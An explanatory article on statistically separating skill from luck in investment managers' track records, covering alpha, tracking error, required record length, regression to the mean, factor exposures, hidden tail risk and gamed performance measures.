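# Separating Skill from Luck in Investment and Forecasting Track Records

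## What a track record is made of

A track record is the list of results that a person, firm or system has produced so far, such as a fund manager's yearly returns, a forecaster's hits and misses, or an advisor's recommendations and their outcomes. People use track records to decide whom to trust with money or decisions. But luck also produces good records. The methods for telling skill from luck are most developed in finance, where thousands of funds publish their returns and mistaking luck for skill costs money.

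Suppose a pension fund is deciding whether to hire a manager who picks US stocks. Over the past ten years, her fund returned an average of 10% a year before fees, 2 percentage points more than the stock index's 8%. If both returns continued for thirty years, the pension fund would end up with about 70% more money before fees than if it had invested in the index.

### Benchmark, skill and luck

Her result has three parts:

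result = benchmark + skill + luck

The benchmark is the result available without skill, here the index's 8%. Skill is the part of the manager's performance that would be expected to recur in new cases of the same kind. Luck is the part due to chance, which averages out over enough independent cases. The pension fund can see her 10% and the index's 8%, but not how the 2-point difference divides between skill and luck. She may have 2 points of skill and no luck, or no skill and 2 points of luck, or she may be a poor manager who loses 1 point a year to the index and had 3 points of luck.

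The pension fund only needs to consider the skill term in its decision. It can buy the benchmark elsewhere for almost nothing. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto, 2013) reports that two large S&P 500 index funds charged 0.12% and 0.09% a year in 2009. Her luck over the next ten years has an expected value of zero, however lucky she was in the last ten.

What counts as luck depends partly on the observer. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) treats luck as whatever lies outside the observer's model of the situation. If the manager bought oil companies shortly before the oil price rose, an outsider with only her returns would have to attribute the gain to chance. A colleague who had read her reasons beforehand might credit her with some of it.

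Finance has its own name for the skill term as estimated from returns. Alpha is the average yearly return above what the benchmark and known risk exposures explain. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, set it up as the constant in a regression:

fund return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market return − risk-free rate) + error

Here β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. If the market earns 8 points more than Treasury bills, a fund with a β of 1.25 should earn 10 points more than bills without any talent. A fund that earns exactly that beats the market by 2 points but has an alpha of zero. Buying stocks at random and holding them should also give an alpha of zero. This zero baseline made the measure useful because earlier studies had mostly ranked funds against one another. Jensen objected that a ranking shows whether fund A is better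 than fund B but not whether either is any good.

From here on, we assume that the pension fund has made this check and that the manager's 2 points are alpha. The arithmetic also assumes that her skill is constant. Cochrane's *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* models each fund's return as a fixed amount of skill plus a fresh draw of luck each period, and he remarks that the constancy of skill is the key to measuring it. If the manager has changed her methods, or if her best analyst left in year six, a ten-year average describes an operation that no longer exists.

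### Measuring an edge against its noise

Her lead averaged 2 points a year, but she was far ahead in some years and behind in others. Tracking error is the yearly standard deviation of a fund's return relative to its benchmark. A fund with an average lead of 2 points and a tracking error of 6% will finish between 4 points behind and 8 points ahead in about two years out of three. Petajisto found an average tracking error of 7.1% for active US stock funds from 1990 to 2009, and 5.9% for the largest group, the "moderately active" funds, so 6% is a fair figure for her. The market's swings are larger than this, but they affect both the fund and the index, so most of the movement cancels when one return is subtracted from the other.

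The standard error is the typical distance between the average she happened to show and the average she would show over an endless run with the same skill. When the years are independent, it equals the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years. For her that is 6 divided by the square root of 10, or about 1.9 points. Cochrane gives a limiting case. A manager who beats the benchmark by exactly 5% every single year has no variation, hence a standard error of zero, and luck cannot explain any of the record. (He has in mind the manager that Bernard Madoff pretended to be, so a record that smooth may have a third explanation.)

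The t-statistic is the estimated edge divided by its standard error. Hers is 2 divided by 1.9, or a little over 1. The usual threshold for treating an edge as more than chance is about 2. A manager with no skill and the same tracking error would match or beat her record about one time in seven.

*False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) describes two mistakes an investor can make when judging a track record. The first, a Type I error, is to mistake luck for skill. Of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will exceed a t-statistic of 2 by chance, and a client who hires one of them pays for skill the manager doesn't have. The second, a Type II error, is to reject a skilled manager. Of 1,000 managers who each have a true edge of 2 percentage points a year and a tracking error of 6%, about 830 will still have a t-statistic below 2 after ten years, and a client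 who requires that threshold will reject them all.

Power is the chance that a test detects skill of a given size when it exists. In this example it is about 17%, because only about 170 of the 1,000 skilled managers pass. With power that low, failing the test is weak evidence that a manager lacks skill. Low power also affects research on whole populations of funds. Harvey and Liu found that one leading method often indicates zero alpha across all funds even when a significant fraction of them outperform.

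Hiring an unskilled manager and passing over a skilled one rarely cost the same, but the conventional bar is set without regard to the difference. Harvey and Liu give the example of an investor who considers a false hire five times as costly as a miss but has no way to include that preference in the standard tools. Rough costs for the pension fund can be worked out from the average fee of 1.27% a year that active funds charged in Petajisto's sample. Ignoring the small fee on an index fund, hiring an unskilled manager loses 1.27 points a year against the index, while passing over a manager with a true 2-point edge forgoes 0.73 points after the fee. The false hire costs more, but less than twice as much. An investor with those costs has little reason to demand a standard of proof that turns away five out of six skilled managers.

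### Regression to the mean

Her record is better used to estimate how much of the 2 points to expect in future than to give her a pass or a fail. The estimate is nearly always lower than the record shows, and a made-up population illustrates why.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 managers, half have a true edge of plus 1 point a year and half have a true edge of minus 1. Over a decade, luck adds 2 points a year to half of each group and subtracts 2 from the other half, leaving 250 managers at plus 3, 250 at plus 1, 250 at minus 1 and 250 at minus 3. Clients hire the top 250, all of whom are skilled. In the next decade, luck again helps half of them and hurts half, so 125 end at plus 3 and 125 at minus 1. Their average falls from plus 3 to plus 1, a loss of two-thirds of their lead.

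This is regression to the mean. When luck contributes to an extreme result, the next result will on average be less extreme. Clients who see this tend to look for a cause, such as complacency or a fund that has grown too big to manage. Those things do occur, but results can regress without them. The 250 managers at the bottom improve from minus 3 to minus 1 without learning anything. Morningstar's *Luck and Skill* reports that the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin draws the same lesson about very long winning streaks, which he attributes to extreme skill and extreme luck together.

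How far a result falls back toward the average depends on how much of the spread between people comes from skill. Cochrane shows how to measure this for a whole population. If no fund had any skill, the funds' results would still differ, by an amount that can be calculated from the volatility of each fund's returns. Any spread beyond that must come from real differences in skill. In published results for US mutual funds, the t-statistics had a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with the 1.18 expected without skill. Because variances add, luck's share is the ratio of the squares, or about 80% of the variance. The remainder reflects real differences between funds, some of them for the worse, but the calculation cannot identify which funds were good.

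Sornette and colleagues describe how Mauboussin used a similar comparison to place games and professions on a line from pure luck to pure skill, with roulette near one end and chess near the other.

To apply this to the manager, the pension fund needs to know how much true alpha varies among managers like her. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) estimated this from the returns of US stock funds between 1984 and 2006. Before expenses, the spread of true alphas fitted a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year. The centre is at zero because, before costs, one active investor's gain over the market is another's loss. Only about one fund in eighteen on that curve has a true alpha of 2 points or more, so taking her record at face value means assuming she is among those few.

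The best estimate of her true alpha is her record multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from skill:

1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 1.9²) ≈ 0.30

2 points × 0.30 ≈ 0.6 points a year

Her estimated edge is positive, and a pension fund that could negotiate a fee well below 0.6% might reasonably hire her. At the average fee of 1.27%, the fund should expect to trail the index, even though she beat it by a wide margin over a decade. The 0.30 is uncertain. Fama and French put the standard deviation of true alpha between 0.75 and 1.75 points, which gives estimates of her edge from 0.3 to 0.9 points, all below the average fee. Evidence from outside the returns, such as a close look at how she makes decisions, could still change the estimate.

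In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) followed 3,400 plan sponsors, the employers and public bodies that run retirement plans, from 1994 to 2003. The sponsors hired managers after large positive excess returns, but those returns did not continue after the hiring. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have done equally well keeping the old one. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the sponsors had chosen carefully, though the result does not rule out other causes.

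### What makes a record informative

Three quantities govern how fast a record becomes informative, and with a formula one can turn them into a required number of years.

The most obvious factor is the size of the edge. If the manager had beaten the index by 4 points a year, her t-statistic after the same ten years would be about 2.1, and with 1 point it would be about 0.5. Real edges in competitive fields tend to be small because rivals are looking for the same opportunities.

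Each outcome in a track record also contains noise. Petajisto found a tracking error of 3.5% among "closet indexers", funds that charge for active management while staying close to the index, and 15.8% among concentrated funds that make a few large bets. A lead of 2 points a year over ten years gives a t-statistic of about 1.8 for the closet indexer and 0.4 for the concentrated fund, so skill is harder to detect in the records of managers who make large bets.

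The last component is the number of independent outcomes, which is easy to overcount. The Growth Fund of America, the largest US stock fund when Petajisto wrote, trailed the S&P 500 by almost 0.5% a year from 1980 to 1998. It then beat the index by 56% between September 1998 and February 2000. Its entire lead over those two decades came from about eighteen months near the peak of the technology boom. An investor who judged the fund by its twenty-year average in 2000 was therefore relying on something closer to one good outcome than to twenty.

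A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain for one city every morning and knows by midnight whether it rained. She has 365 outcomes a year, which provide many separate tests even though neighbouring days resemble each other. Anyone with a rule for scoring probabilities against outcomes can learn a good deal about her skill in a year or two. She also learns about herself from this quick, regular feedback, and Sornette and colleagues argue that merit comes to outweigh luck under such conditions.

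Some advisors work on decisions that take ten years to play out, such as where to build a port or which line of research to fund. If an advisor makes one such recommendation a month for ten years, she will have made 120, but the first outcome arrives at the end of year ten and the last at the end of year twenty. All 120 ten-year periods also overlap around the end of year ten, so one recession at that point could make the whole set look worse or better than it was. Even a forty-year career holds only four ten-year periods that do not overlap. She may be as skilled as the weather forecaster, but her clients will have retired before they can tell from her record.

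People have begun asking AI systems long-range questions like these. A language model can answer thousands of them in an afternoon, but the outcomes won't be known for ten years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Anyone who wants to act on its advice has to decide how much to trust it based on a much shorter record.

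## How many years of returns one manager needs

After ten years, the pension fund's manager has an average lead of 2 percentage points, a tracking error of 6% and a t-statistic of a little over 1. The fund could keep watching until her t-statistic reaches 2. We can calculate how long that would take from the definitions of the standard error and the t-statistic.

### The record-length formula

Her standard error after T independent years is the tracking error divided by √T, so her t-statistic is

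t = alpha × √T ÷ tracking error

Rearranging for √T and squaring both sides gives

T = (t × tracking error ÷ alpha)²

The manager needs (2 × 6 ÷ 2)², or 36, years of returns. That is 26 more than she has now, provided her average lead stays the same.

Because of the square, halving a manager's edge quadruples the years needed, and so does doubling the tracking error. Brad Steiman of Dimensional, a fund company, published the figures below in an Advisor.ca article that urges investors to buy markets rather than managers. He gives 6% as a representative tracking error for active US stock funds.

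Years of returns needed for a t-statistic of 2:

| Tracking error | Alpha 1% | Alpha 2% | Alpha 3% | Alpha 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 64 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 6% | 144 | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| 8% | 256 | 64 | 28 | 16 |

Index Fund Advisors (IFA), a US firm that sells index investing, made the same calculation for active managers with at least 20 years of returns and found that 127 years were needed. With a tracking error of 6%, that corresponds to a lead of about 1 percentage point a year. The figure is high mostly because these managers' leads were small, and a manager with a larger lead would need less time.

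Sornette and colleagues set t to 1 in the same formula, which gives the time at which skill and luck contribute equally to a result. Before then, luck contributes more. They estimate this time at 4 to 36 years for typical investments. For the manager it is nine years, so her ten-year record only just exceeds it. They also simulated populations whose members differed in skill and in how much risk they took. When an investor had to choose among them well before skill and luck contributed equally, the middle performers gave better risk-adjusted results than the top ones, because the top group contained so many people who had taken large risks and been lucky.

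Steiman writes that after 36 years an investor can be 95% sure that the manager's true alpha is not zero. But a t-statistic of 2 means that a manager with no skill would do this well about one time in forty. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among five common errors. To find the chance that she is skilled, the pension fund also needs to know how common skill is. Fama and French's bell curve of true alphas gives about a 94% chance that her alpha is positive. Steiman's 95% is close to that, but it would be further off in a population where skill was rarer.

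The larger problem for the pension fund is that a positive alpha may not cover her fee. On the same assumptions, the best estimate of her alpha after 36 years is 1.2 points, and the chance that it exceeds the average fee of 1.27% is slightly under half. Only 0.73 points of her 2-point lead are above that fee, and by the same formula the fund would need about 270 years of returns to get a t-statistic of 2 on that part.

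### Why 36 years is not enough

The calculation so far assumes that the manager's observed average will match her true alpha. If her true alpha is 2 points, luck will push her 36-year average below 2 about half the time, so her t-statistic will exceed 2 only about half the time. A client who waits 36 years and then applies the test will turn away about half of all managers with that alpha.

To have a better chance of passing, her expected t-statistic must be far enough above the threshold that ordinary bad luck does not pull it below. The usual target for power is 80%. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. The exact threshold for the usual 5% test is 1.96, so her expected t-statistic has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80:

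T = (2.80 × 6 ÷ 2)² ≈ 71 years

Her chance of passing rises from 17% after ten years to about 30% after twenty and about 64% after fifty. Doubling any figure in the table gives the approximate time needed for an 80% chance of passing (80% power), because 2.80² is nearly twice 2².

Steiman suggests a stricter test, in which the manager must pass in two separate periods. In the standard case each period is 36 years, so the test takes 72 years, almost the same as the power calculation. A skilled manager has a 50% chance of passing in each period and therefore a 25% chance of passing in both, compared with about 80% for a single test on all 72 years. An unskilled manager has about a one in 1,600 chance of passing the two-part test, compared with one in forty for the single test.

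Low power also inflates the records of managers who pass early. After ten years her standard error is 1.9 points, so she needs an observed lead of at least 3.8 points a year to pass. If her true edge is 2 points, luck must add at least another 1.8. A client who hires managers as soon as they reach the threshold will hire some skilled ones, but should expect about half of their observed lead, or less, to continue.

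### Why daily returns do not shorten the wait

Using the manager's daily returns over ten years, about 2,520 of them, gives the same answer as using her ten annual returns. Her average daily lead is 2 points divided by 252, or about 0.008 points. Her daily tracking error is 6% divided by the square root of 252, or about 0.38%. Dividing that by the square root of 2,520 gives a standard error of about 0.0075 points, so her t-statistic is still a little over 1. Daily data provide more observations, but her lead is much smaller relative to the noise in a day than in a year, and the two effects cancel.

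*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) explains why only a longer period, not more frequent measurement, makes an estimate of average return more precise. An investment's average growth rate depends only on its starting value, its final value and the time between them. If it grows from $100 to $200 in ten years, someone who recorded its price every day has the same estimate as someone who recorded only the first and last prices. The paper studies the US stock market, but the argument applies equally to a fund's lead over its benchmark.

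Unlike average return, volatility can be estimated more precisely from more frequent data, because each day's movement adds information about how large the movements usually are. Merton calculates that, over a 52-year history, the error in a variance estimate is about nineteen times larger with annual data than with daily data. Ten yearly results would put the manager's tracking error at 6%, plus or minus about 1.3 points. Daily results over the same decade would reduce that uncertainty to less than 0.1 points. The pension fund can therefore learn quite early how noisy her returns are and how long it will have to wait to judge her skill, but more frequent data won't shorten that wait.

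Even half a century of returns leaves a stock market's average yearly return uncertain. In Merton's data, US stocks had an average yearly standard deviation of 20.4% over the 52 years to 1978, so the standard error of their average yearly return was about 2.8 percentage points.

A simple calculation from daily data also understates volatility. The closing value of an index uses each stock's last trade, and some of those trades took place hours before the close, so part of one day's news appears in the next day's figure. Merton had to correct for this, and an investor who does not may underestimate the noise in a manager's record.

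### The same question as a Sharpe ratio

Investors often express a record as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If the benchmark replaces the risk-free rate, the ratio becomes alpha divided by tracking error. This manager's annual ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The record-length formula can then be written as T = (t ÷ ratio)².

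The ratio is itself an estimate. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived its standard error, which for n independent returns from a bell curve is

standard error = √((1 + SR²/2) ÷ n)

Here SR is the ratio for a single period, such as a month, and n is the number of periods. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return, and the SR²/2 comes from uncertainty about the volatility. The manager's monthly ratio is about 0.1, so the second term is negligible for her, though it matters more for high ratios. Lo also showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not always give the correct yearly ratio. If good months tend to follow good months, yearly results vary more than that shortcut implies, and the true yearly ratio is lower.

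In 2012 Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, extended the calculation to returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their minimum track record length is the number of periods needed to conclude, at a chosen level of confidence, that the true ratio is above a threshold SR*:

minimum length = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × (z ÷ (SR − SR*))²

Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis, γ₄, measures how often extreme results occur and equals 3 for a bell curve. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, the square bracket reduces to Lo's 1 + SR²/2. Negative skewness or a kurtosis above 3 makes the bracket larger, so a longer record is needed.

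*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) calculates how many years of returns are needed, in a range of cases, to show that an annual Sharpe ratio is above zero. The table gives the results, and its last column assumes returns with a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

| Observed yearly ratio | Daily returns, bell curve | Monthly returns, bell curve | Monthly returns, skewed and fat-tailed |
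|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

These waits are shorter than those from the record-length formula with t = 2, mainly because 1.645 is a lower threshold. At a ratio of 0.5, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take 16 years. Daily data help slightly because they reduce the uncertainty about volatility, as Merton's argument implies.

The correction for skewness and fat tails adds about half to the wait at a ratio of 2 but only about an eighth at 0.5. For the pension fund's manager, returns of that shape would raise the 36 years to about 39. López de Prado also gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns, a yearly ratio of 1.59, a skewness of about −2.4 and a kurtosis of about 10. The formula requires about 35 months for this fund, compared with 15 if its returns followed a bell curve. At two years it would have passed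 on the simpler calculation and failed on the corrected one. (Funds that in effect sell insurance against rare losses have returns of this kind, and the correction can only use losses that have already happened.)

The choice of threshold can matter more than the shape of the returns. López de Prado applied the formula to hedge fund indexes, which each average many funds with a similar style. One index had a yearly ratio of 0.506. It would take 11.4 years of returns to show that its true ratio was above zero, but more than 77,000 years to show that it was above 0.5, because 0.506 is so close to 0.5.

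### How long a skilled manager can trail

Waiting for enough returns is harder when the manager is behind, and even a skilled manager can trail the index for years. If her true edge is 2 percentage points a year and her tracking error is 6%, she has about a 37% chance of trailing in any single year, a 23% chance over five years, and a 15% chance over the decade that a new client examines.

In a 2019 paper described by IFA, *Are Relative Performance Measures Useless?*, Paul Kaplan and Maciej Kowara studied how long such spells last. They simulated managers with positive, zero and negative skill and compared the results with the records of global stock funds. A manager skilled enough to have a 75% chance of beating the benchmark over fifteen years could easily trail it for nine and a half of those years and still finish ahead. The real funds that outperformed over the fifteen years went through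 losing periods of nine to eleven years, on average.

A losing period here is one in which the fund's total return was below the benchmark's, so it can include some good years. Kaplan and Kowara's skilled manager is also weaker than the pension fund's manager would be with a true edge of 2 points, since she would have about a 90% chance of winning over fifteen years. And a researcher with the whole record can pick out the worst stretch, which will be longer than the typical stretch an investor meets after choosing a start date in advance. Even so, a client who dismisses managers after three or five bad years will dismiss many good ones. Losing funds can have long winning spells for the same reason, so patience alone does not help a client who has hired the wrong manager.

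### When the edge changes

All these waiting times hold only if the manager's alpha stays the same for decades. If she started at 30, she would be 66 after 36 years, and Steiman notes that she would be retired by the time anyone was confident in her. A successor could continue the fund, but the later returns would then reflect the successor's skill.

Success can also reduce an edge. Steiman points out that a manager with proven skill can raise her fees until they take most of her alpha, or accept so much new money that her good ideas no longer make much difference. Suppose a manager can earn at most $40 million a year from mispriced small companies. That is 4 percentage points on a $1 billion fund but 1 point on a $4 billion fund. If she puts the extra money into stock picks with no edge and her tracking error stays at 6%, the record she needs grows from 9 years to 144.

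Markets change too. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill*, a post on a trader's blog, notes that skill at exploiting a market anomaly can disappear suddenly when too many others trade on it. The noise in returns also varies. Merton found that the yearly volatility of US stocks averaged 27.9% from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978.

A long record can hide changes in skill. A manager with a 4-point edge for eighteen years and none for the next eighteen has the same expected 36-year average, and the same expected t-statistic of 2, as one with a steady 2-point edge. Both are equally likely to pass the test, although the first has had no skill for the last eighteen years.

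Giving recent years more weight helps with this, but it also discards information. Suppose the manager's alpha drifts at random, by about a quarter of a point in a typical year. Even with the best possible weighting, the standard error of her current alpha never falls below about 1.2 points, however long the record. An endless record would therefore be only as precise as about 25 years of returns from a manager whose skill stayed constant. If her alpha drifts by half a point a year, that falls to about 12 years. In both cases, an estimated alpha of 2 points would have a t-statistic below 2, no matter how many more years of returns were added.

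### When a short record is enough

These problems mostly affect small edges in noisy portfolios. Suppose another manager beats her benchmark by 6 points a year with a tracking error of 3%. She needs (2 × 3 ÷ 6)², or one year, to reach a t-statistic of 2, and about two years give her an 80% chance of passing, so her skill has little time to fade before a client can detect it.

Lower noise can reduce the years needed as much as a higher alpha can. Price Action Lab repeats a podcast example from Kenneth French, co-author of the study of true alphas. A manager with an alpha of 5% and a volatility of 20%, about the same as the market's, needs 64 years of returns. A manager with the same alpha and a tracking error of 6% needs a little under six. Measuring a manager against a suitable benchmark can remove some of the noise.

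Large edges are rare among stock funds. On Fama and French's bell curve, only about one fund in 1,500 has a true alpha of 4 points or more. A high ratio of edge to noise more often comes from making many separate bets. Suppose a firm employs 36 traders in unrelated markets, each with equal capital, an edge of 2 points and a tracking error of 6%. Any one of them needs 36 years of returns to show skill. The firm's average edge is still 2 points, but the traders' separate runs of luck partly cancel, so its tracking error is 6% divided by the square root of 36, or 1%, and it needs only one year. Daily data would not shorten the wait for a single trader, because they divide the same bets into smaller pieces, while each additional trader adds a new bet with its own edge.

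The firm's record shows that the traders have an edge as a group, but not which of them are skilled. The one-year figure holds only if their results are independent. If the correlation between each pair of traders is only 0.1, the firm's tracking error rises from 1% to about 2.1%, and the time needed to detect the edge rises from one year to four and a half.

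## Ruling out market exposure, hidden risk and gamed records

The record-length formula allows only for skill and ordinary luck. But a fund can also beat its index for a decade because it carries more of some risk that happened to pay well, or because it is exposed to a rare loss that has not happened yet. Waiting longer is a slow and unreliable way to find this out, so a client needs a separate check for each. (AI systems tested on past data add look-ahead, where information from after the decision date reaches the system.)

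### Splitting a return into exposures and alpha

Jensen's regression corrects only for a fund's exposure to the market, and researchers now usually correct for three more exposures. Christiansen, Grønborg and Nielsen (2018), in *Mutual Fund Selection for Realistically Short Samples*, write out the version that Mark Carhart used in his 1997 study of whether winning funds keep winning:

fund return − risk-free rate = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + error

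The market factor is the same as in Jensen's regression. The size factor is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. The value factor is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus the return on expensive ones. The momentum factor is the return on stocks that have recently risen minus the return on those that have recently fallen. Each slope measures how strongly the fund's return moves with that factor.

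Suppose a second manager has the same ten-year record as the pension fund's candidate, 10% a year against the index's 8%. Treasury bills paid 2%, so her fund earned 8 points more than bills and the market earned 6 points more. A regression on her monthly returns gives the following made-up slopes:

| Source of return | Slope | Factor's yearly return (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
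| Market | 1.05 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Size | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Value | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Momentum | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Alpha | | | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

None of her 2-point lead over the index is alpha. It came from taking slightly more market risk than the index and leaning towards small, cheap and recently rising companies during a decade when all of these raised returns. The pension fund could have bought nearly the same mixture through index funds. If she runs the fund exactly as before, but the size factor earns nothing in the next decade and the value factor loses 3 points a year, she will only match the index.

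The regression assumes that the slopes stay fixed. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a hypothetical fund that held the US market with twofold leverage from January 1926 to June 1968, then bet against it with the same leverage until December 2010. The fund's slope on the market over the whole period is zero, so a single regression treats all of its returns as unrelated to the market. Yet by mid-1968 the fund had multiplied its investors' money by 226 without any skill. Separate regressions on each half would reveal the market exposure, with slopes of about 2 and −2, but would give noisier estimates of alpha.

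Changing exposures can also be a sign of skill. Foster and colleagues point out that a manager who moves money into the market before it rises is as useful to an investor as one who picks good stocks, and they define a broader alpha that counts both skills.

Christiansen and colleagues mention that alpha is also less reliable for investments that do not respond to the market in a straight line. A fund may barely react to ordinary rises and falls but lose most of its value in a crash. If the record contains no crash, the regression cannot estimate that loss.

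### A rare, large loss

Consider a fund that gains 4% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 76% in the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the years are independent and that Treasury bills pay nothing. The fund's expected yearly return is

0.95 × 4% − 0.05 × 76% = 3.8% − 3.8% = 0

The chance of ten winning years in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of twenty is about 36%. An investor who looks at the fund after ten good years sees a 4% return every year and no volatility. The standard error is zero, as in Cochrane's limiting case, but a zero standard error rules out luck only if past variation is a fair sample of future variation. The true standard deviation, counting the bad year, is about 17%, which would give those ten years a t-statistic of about 0.7.

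An investor who puts in $100 has $148 after ten good years. If the bad year comes next, she is left with $36.

A perfect ten-year record is therefore weak evidence that a fund is safe when hidden losses are common. Suppose that of 100 funds selling this kind of return, 10 earn 4% a year safely and 90 are exposed to the rare loss. After ten years, all 10 safe funds have perfect records, but so do about 54 of the others. The share of safe funds among those with perfect records has risen only from 10% to 16%. An exposed fund's chance of an unbroken record would fall to one in twenty only after about 58 years.

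The usual way to produce such returns is to sell insurance against market falls. A put option pays its buyer if a price drops below a set level, and the seller collects a premium for taking that risk. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a 2001 example from Andrew Lo, in which a fund repeatedly sells options that pay out if the S&P 500 falls by more than about 7% within one to three months. The paper also cites 2004 research that found many stock hedge funds had returns resembling those of an option seller. This resemblance does not prove intent to deceive, because a manager may honestly believe that she has found a mispriced risk, but her investors face the same loss either way.

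The best check for a hidden loss is to look at what the fund owns and owes. A client who can see the positions can work out how much they would lose if the market fell by 30% in a month, even if no such fall occurred during the record. Without the positions, an analyst can add the returns of an option-selling strategy to the regression as another factor. This helps only if the fund's exposure resembles that strategy and has already affected the fund's returns.

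### Imitating a skilled manager

Foster and Young showed how a manager without skill can report a gain by taking a hidden risk. Suppose the manager has $100 and wants to report a 10% gain. He sells 110 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain date. He chooses the level so that each option sells for one-eleventh of a dollar, which brings in $10. He now has $110, exactly enough to pay all the buyers. If the market stays above the level, he keeps the $110 and reports his gain. If the market ends below it, he pays out everything and the fund has nothing left.

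Buyers will pay about one-eleventh of a dollar only if the chance of a payout is about one in eleven. (It is usually somewhat lower, because people pay extra for insurance.) The imitator therefore survives with a probability of at least 10/11, which is 1 ÷ 1.1. He can repeat the trade every year, and after T years of leading the benchmark by a fraction g his chance of still being in business is at least

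1 ÷ (1 + g)^T

He does not need to know how the skilled manager earns her returns. He only needs to know how large they are.

| Yearly lead | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 36 years | Years until the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 151 |
| 4% | 68% | 24% | 76 |
| 10% | 39% | 3% | 31 |

An imitator has about a four in five chance of matching the ten-year record of the pension fund's manager, compared with one in seven for an unskilled stock picker. About half of all imitators would still be in business after the 36 years it takes for her t-statistic to reach 2. Small leads are the easiest to fake because the imitator needs to take only a small risk of ruin each year.

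An imitator can collect large fees before the fund fails. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that charges "two and twenty", meaning 2% of the assets plus 20% of the gains above the benchmark. If the fund appears to beat a 5% risk-free rate by 10% a year, an imitator can expect more than $40 million in fees over ten years. A manager who really produced those returns would earn more than $80 million.

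Changing how managers are paid doesn't solve the problem. If investors withhold the bonus until the end of year ten, the imitator has only a 38.6% chance of collecting it, but a fund that survives that long will have grown to $352 million, and his expected bonus is still $43.3 million. Paying bonuses only when the fund reaches a new high doesn't stop him, because an imitator who keeps the money in Treasury bills reaches a new high every year until the fund collapses. Foster and Young calculate that if managers had to put up a deposit and forfeit it after a loss, any deposit large enough to deter a risk-neutral imitator would also deter a skilled manager, because she could earn high returns on that money if it were not tied up.

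The argument assumes that investors see the fund's returns but not its positions, and that the imitator can sell options at fair prices on an asset whose price moves without sudden jumps. It also assumes that the record he copies never falls behind the benchmark in a reporting period, and that he is willing to risk ruin, although Foster and Young note that a cautious imitator could spread the risk over several funds that appear to be separate. The theorem shows what an imitator could do, but it doesn't show how many managers do it.

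Most of the threat disappears when investors can see a manager's positions. If the pension fund's manager buys listed stocks in an account that the pension fund can inspect, she cannot sell options there unnoticed, and her record is again a question of skill, exposure and ordinary luck. Investors in a hedge fund that keeps its positions secret cannot make this check. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version published in 2010, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their return histories alone.

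### Measures that resist manipulation

A client who sees only returns can still use a stricter test. Foster and colleagues built one from Markov's inequality, which implies that a quantity that cannot fall below zero and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The analyst subtracts the risk-free rate and the effect of the market from each period's return, then compounds what is left. At these adjusted returns, a manager without skill has at most a 5% chance of growing $1 to more than $20, even by selling options.

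An invented fund that held the S&P 500 and sold options to add 2% every six months failed the stricter test. The ordinary regression gave its alpha a t-statistic of 17, but the stricter test gave a 14% chance that a manager without skill would do as well. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, passed. Its market-adjusted value grew 79-fold between November 1976 and December 2010. The chance of this happening without skill is at most about 1.3%, but that figure doesn't allow for Berkshire having been picked because of its record.

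The simple version of the test would take more than 150 years for the pension fund's manager. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by calculating what her returns would have been with borrowed money, after paying for insurance against a total loss. With her 2-point edge and 6% tracking error, the best leverage is about 5.6 times, and the expected time to reach twenty-fold growth falls to about 54 years if the insurance is cheap. It is cheap only when the seller can see and price the risk. For Berkshire with three times leverage, they used market prices to estimate the insurance cost at 0.12% a month. They could not apply the leveraged test to the option-selling fund because its returns could not be insured.

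Managers can also manipulate the measures that investors use to rank funds. A manager who has had a lucky first half of the year can raise her expected Sharpe ratio for the whole year by cutting risk in the second half, without any information about the market. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that such gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They worked out what a measure would have to look like for an uninformed manager to gain nothing by it. For yearly returns it is

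score = ln(average of [(1 + fund return) ÷ (1 + risk-free rate)]^(1 − ρ)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises losses and is typically between 2 and 4. The result can be read as a yearly return after a deduction for risk.

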